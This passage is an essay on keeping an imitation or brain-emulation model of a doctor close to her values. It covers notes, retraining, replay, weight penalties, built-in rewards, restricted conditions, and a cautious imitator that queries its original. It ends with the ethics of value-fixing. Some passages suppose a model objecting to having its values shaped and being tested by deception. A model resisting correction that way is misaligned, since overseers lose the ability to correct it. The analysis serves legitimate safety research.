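Developers could freeze the model's weights and let it leave notes for itself. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes doubts that notes can replace learning. He imagines a language model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed and then given textbooks on the subject. Nobody has done this experiment, but he argues that with frozen weights the model would read the textbooks and its own notes afresh each time, and never build up the understanding of earlier ideas that the later ones require. One critic replied that a model might learn to write explanations it could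 quickly absorb.

If the doctor's model lost a patient through haste, a note about it might make the model check doses twice, but probably wouldn't make it uneasy whenever the waiting room filled up, as the experience might have made the doctor. Notes can also preserve a change in values after the model is reset. If the model grows impatient one afternoon and writes that patients take advantage of anyone who lets them talk, the next morning's copy will begin by reading that note.

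### New recordings of the living person

Developers could regularly retrain the model on new recordings of the doctor instead of keeping it fixed. Suppose the gap between the model and the doctor grows by 2 points a month, and each monthly retraining removes 80% of it. The gap will settle at 2/0.8, or 2.5 points, just before each retraining. If the model runs five times faster than she does, the gap grows by 10 points between retrainings and settles at 12.5.

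This safeguard works only while the doctor keeps returning to the scanner, and each session erases some of what the model has correctly learned from its own patients along with its errors.

### Old data and penalties on change

Two other methods aim to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Replay mixes old training examples with the new ones, and a weight penalty makes it costly for weights to move away from their earlier values. We can compare them in the two-weight model, which started at (0.5, 0.5) and whose developers wanted it to help strangers as readily as friends. With a penalty, the loss becomes

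L = ½(y − 1)² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on strangers' requests until the weights settle gives these results:

| Safeguard | Response to strangers | Response to friends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 9) | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Replay of friends' requests | 1 | 1 |

The penalty preserves the response to friends only by hindering the change the developers wanted. Replay preserves that response and allows the change because the weights (1, 0) fit both the old and new examples.

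Replay protects only what is in the old data, though. Replaying recordings of rats that had never lacked salt wouldn't protect their disposition to seek it when they do. Some penalties resist changes to a weight more strongly if the model's fit to the old data depends on it more, and they would leave that disposition unprotected for the same reason. Replay can also preserve habits the person would have given up. Suppose the doctor double-checked 20% of routine prescriptions when she was recorded, and losing a patient would have raised this to 80%. If developers train her model on equal amounts of old and new data, it will double-check about 50%.

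It is also uncertain how well such methods would work in a brain model. Research on continual learning has focused on programs that learn to recognise new categories. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that current methods often fail on other tasks, including in robotics.

### A built-in reward system

Developers could also give the model an artificial version of the brain's innate reward system and a plasticity rule. Unlike the other safeguards, this one is meant to make the model change as the person would, even after experiences she never had. That makes it the closest match to value stability, but it is also the hardest to build.

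The developers would have to know what the doctor's brain registers as good, and how strongly. Suppose her brain gives a patient's relief a score of 4 and a patient's praise a score of 2, but the developers set both to 3 in the model. The doctor will learn to prefer seriously ill patients who never thank her to healthy ones who praise her, while the model will learn to like both equally. The model might seem normal for the first month, because it starts with the preferences she had already learned.

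Devaluation tests and separated rewards could help the developers correct the scores, at least for rewards that researchers can control. A mistake in the plasticity rule would cause further errors. An explicit reward system also allows the tampering Byrnes worries about. An owner who wanted a more obedient doctor could raise the score for pleasing the manager.

### Familiar conditions only

Developers could restrict the model to conditions like those in its training recordings and pass anything else to a person. The doctor's model could treat ordinary patients in her clinic, for example, but not run a hospital. This is probably the easiest safeguard to apply, but it rules out many of the uses people might want such a model for.

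It also requires the developers to recognise what is unfamiliar. A program could flag a patient with a disease that never appeared in the recordings, but it might miss that the model is on its thousandth consultation in a row without sleep, because the patient and the room would look normal. The limits therefore have to cover how long the model has run and what state it is in, as well as what it sees.

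### Asking the original when in doubt

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that asks the person it is copying for help when it is unsure what they would do. Unlike DAgger, which also consults the expert, this method doesn't assume that the imitator can restart the task after a mistake.

The imitator gives each of many candidate models of the person a probability based on how well that model has predicted the person's choices so far. It keeps a candidate if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it.

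Suppose a patient asks the doctor's model whether an illness is serious, and three candidates remain:

| | Answer plainly | Soften the answer | Avoid the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Candidate 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Candidate 3 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Lowest | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to 70%, so the model answers by itself 70% of the time and asks the doctor the other 30%. It never avoids the question on its own, because two candidates assign that action zero probability. When the model asks the doctor, her reply changes the candidates' probabilities.

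Cohen and colleagues proved that such an imitator asks questions less often over time, although it may never stop. They also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge throughout remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, but the upper limit on its probability rises the longer the imitator runs. This guarantee holds while the correct candidate remains among those the imitator considers. If that candidate starts with a probability of w, the chance that it always remains among them is at least 1 − α/w.

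They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client would quit after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer followed the agent's usual pattern. The simulation used about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those.

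The proven limits are far weaker than this. Suppose there are three actions, w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million. The correct candidate then has at least a 99% chance of never being dropped. But the theorem limits only the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and here that limit is about 7 × 10³¹, far too high to be useful in a clinic.

The proofs also assume that one of the candidates describes the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues accept is unrealistic in many settings. A candidate may depend on everything that has happened so far, so in principle it could include how the doctor learns, but it would have to describe that learning exactly too. Developers also have to choose a suitable α, and the paper offers no general method for doing so. The guarantees about events further assume that the world responds to an action the same way regardless of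 who chose it, but a patient may react differently to bad news from a machine than from a doctor.

The method could help with rewards that always occurred together. If some candidates treat thanks as the doctor's reward and others treat recovery as her reward, their predictions will differ the first time a patient recovers without thanking her, which will trigger a query. But this requires candidates of both kinds. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero always ended at (0.5, 0.5), so a hundred networks trained this way would make identical predictions. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the method, one critic similarly warned that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike.

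Another critic described a case where the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. If a million wrong candidates each make their one mistake at a different moment, the imitator may have to ask a million times. A defender of the method thought this pattern was very unlikely in practice.

The imitator also needs someone to ask. If the doctor in the example is dead, her model cannot ask her the 30% of the time that it would need to. It could stop, pass the decision to someone else or follow its most probable candidate, but the guarantee covers none of these. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example in the middle of an operation. The discussion also raises the possibility that many such systems could stop at once, and ten thousand copies of one doctor might well do so.

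Speed causes a similar problem. Suppose one question comes up in each hour of the model's own time, and the doctor takes a minute to answer it. If the model ran at 60 times human speed, she would have to answer questions continuously. At a thousand times human speed, each hour of real time would bring her almost 17 hours of questions. As with DAgger, she would also be answering without having lived through the model's past.

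The method detects disagreement among the candidates about what the doctor would do, but it doesn't address her own doubt. If she is as unsure as her model, the method treats whatever she chooses as correct, because it aims only to match her. If every candidate predicts that she is equally likely to choose either of two options, the lowest probabilities for each option add up to 100%, and the model acts without her input.

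Developers might also combine imitation with a reward, as when the clinic rewards its model for speed but penalises it for departing from the doctor's behaviour. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that such a penalty can fail. An ordinary predictor gives some probability to strange actions when it is uncertain, so a model trained for reward can take those actions without a large penalty. They propose basing the penalty on the cautious imitator instead.

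In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic about imitation in general. They reject six arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Even if they are right, a model that poses no such threat could still become less kind than the person it copied.

### How tightly should developers hold a model's values?

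Any safeguard that resists change will block some good changes along with the bad ones. Suppose an experience would move one of the doctor's values by c points. Her model's learning would move its value by the same amount plus a random error of typical size σ. If a safeguard lets through only a share g of any change, the typical gap between the model and the doctor is

√((1 − g)²c² + g²σ²)

With σ at 5 points, the gap looks like this:

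| How far the doctor would change | Model can't change (g = 0) | Model changes freely (g = 1) | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 5 | 1.9 (g = 0.14) |
| 10 points | 10 | 5 | 4.5 (g = 0.8) |

A frozen model stays closer to the doctor than one that learns badly if she would have changed little that year, but ends up further from her if she would have changed a lot. To choose g, the developers would need to know how much she would have changed, and the best way to find out is to observe her.

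Keeping a model's values fixed also raises a moral objection. People give up prejudices and leave religions, and most of us would consider it seriously wrong for someone else to prevent them. This objection applies most strongly to freezing, resets and penalties. A well-designed reward system would let the model revise its values as the doctor might have. But after ten years of its own life, the model might reasonably object even to being made to become the person she would have been.

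In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) explore the moral problem through Emma, a fictional emulation that a company bases on the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When she makes choices the company dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It also resets her to rested states so that she works better, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Doing this to a human would amount to brainwashing and stunting, and Bradley and Saad argue that it would plausibly wrong Emma too.

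Tests of value stability can cause similar problems. Emma's owners want to know how she will behave when nobody is watching, so they deceive her into thinking she has escaped. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. Researchers might have to make the doctor's model despair to learn how it would act in that state.

Emma has the causal structure of a brain, while a recording-trained model may have a very different structure, so the case for Emma being conscious is stronger. But Bradley and Saad argue that treating her this way would need a justification even if there were only a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to a human's. If that chance applied to the doctor's model, running ten thousand copies would in expectation be like holding a hundred people's values fixed.

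The doctor could consent before anyone copied her, and the model might remember agreeing. That is better consent than Emma's owners could get, since they shaped her values before they could ask her. But Bradley and Saad point out that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later. A model that is reset to the same saved state every morning will agree every morning, even if it would have changed its mind given a week to think.

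Restricting the model's actions is easier to justify than restricting how its values develop. Hospitals already stop doctors from approving their own research or prescribing certain drugs on their own, and few people think this wrongs the doctors. Developers could let the model's values develop while limiting its responsibilities and letting people overrule it. Bradley and Saad would still object if this meant confining the model or denying it any say in the rules it lived under. The clinic might also end up with a model that no longer wanted to be a doctor.
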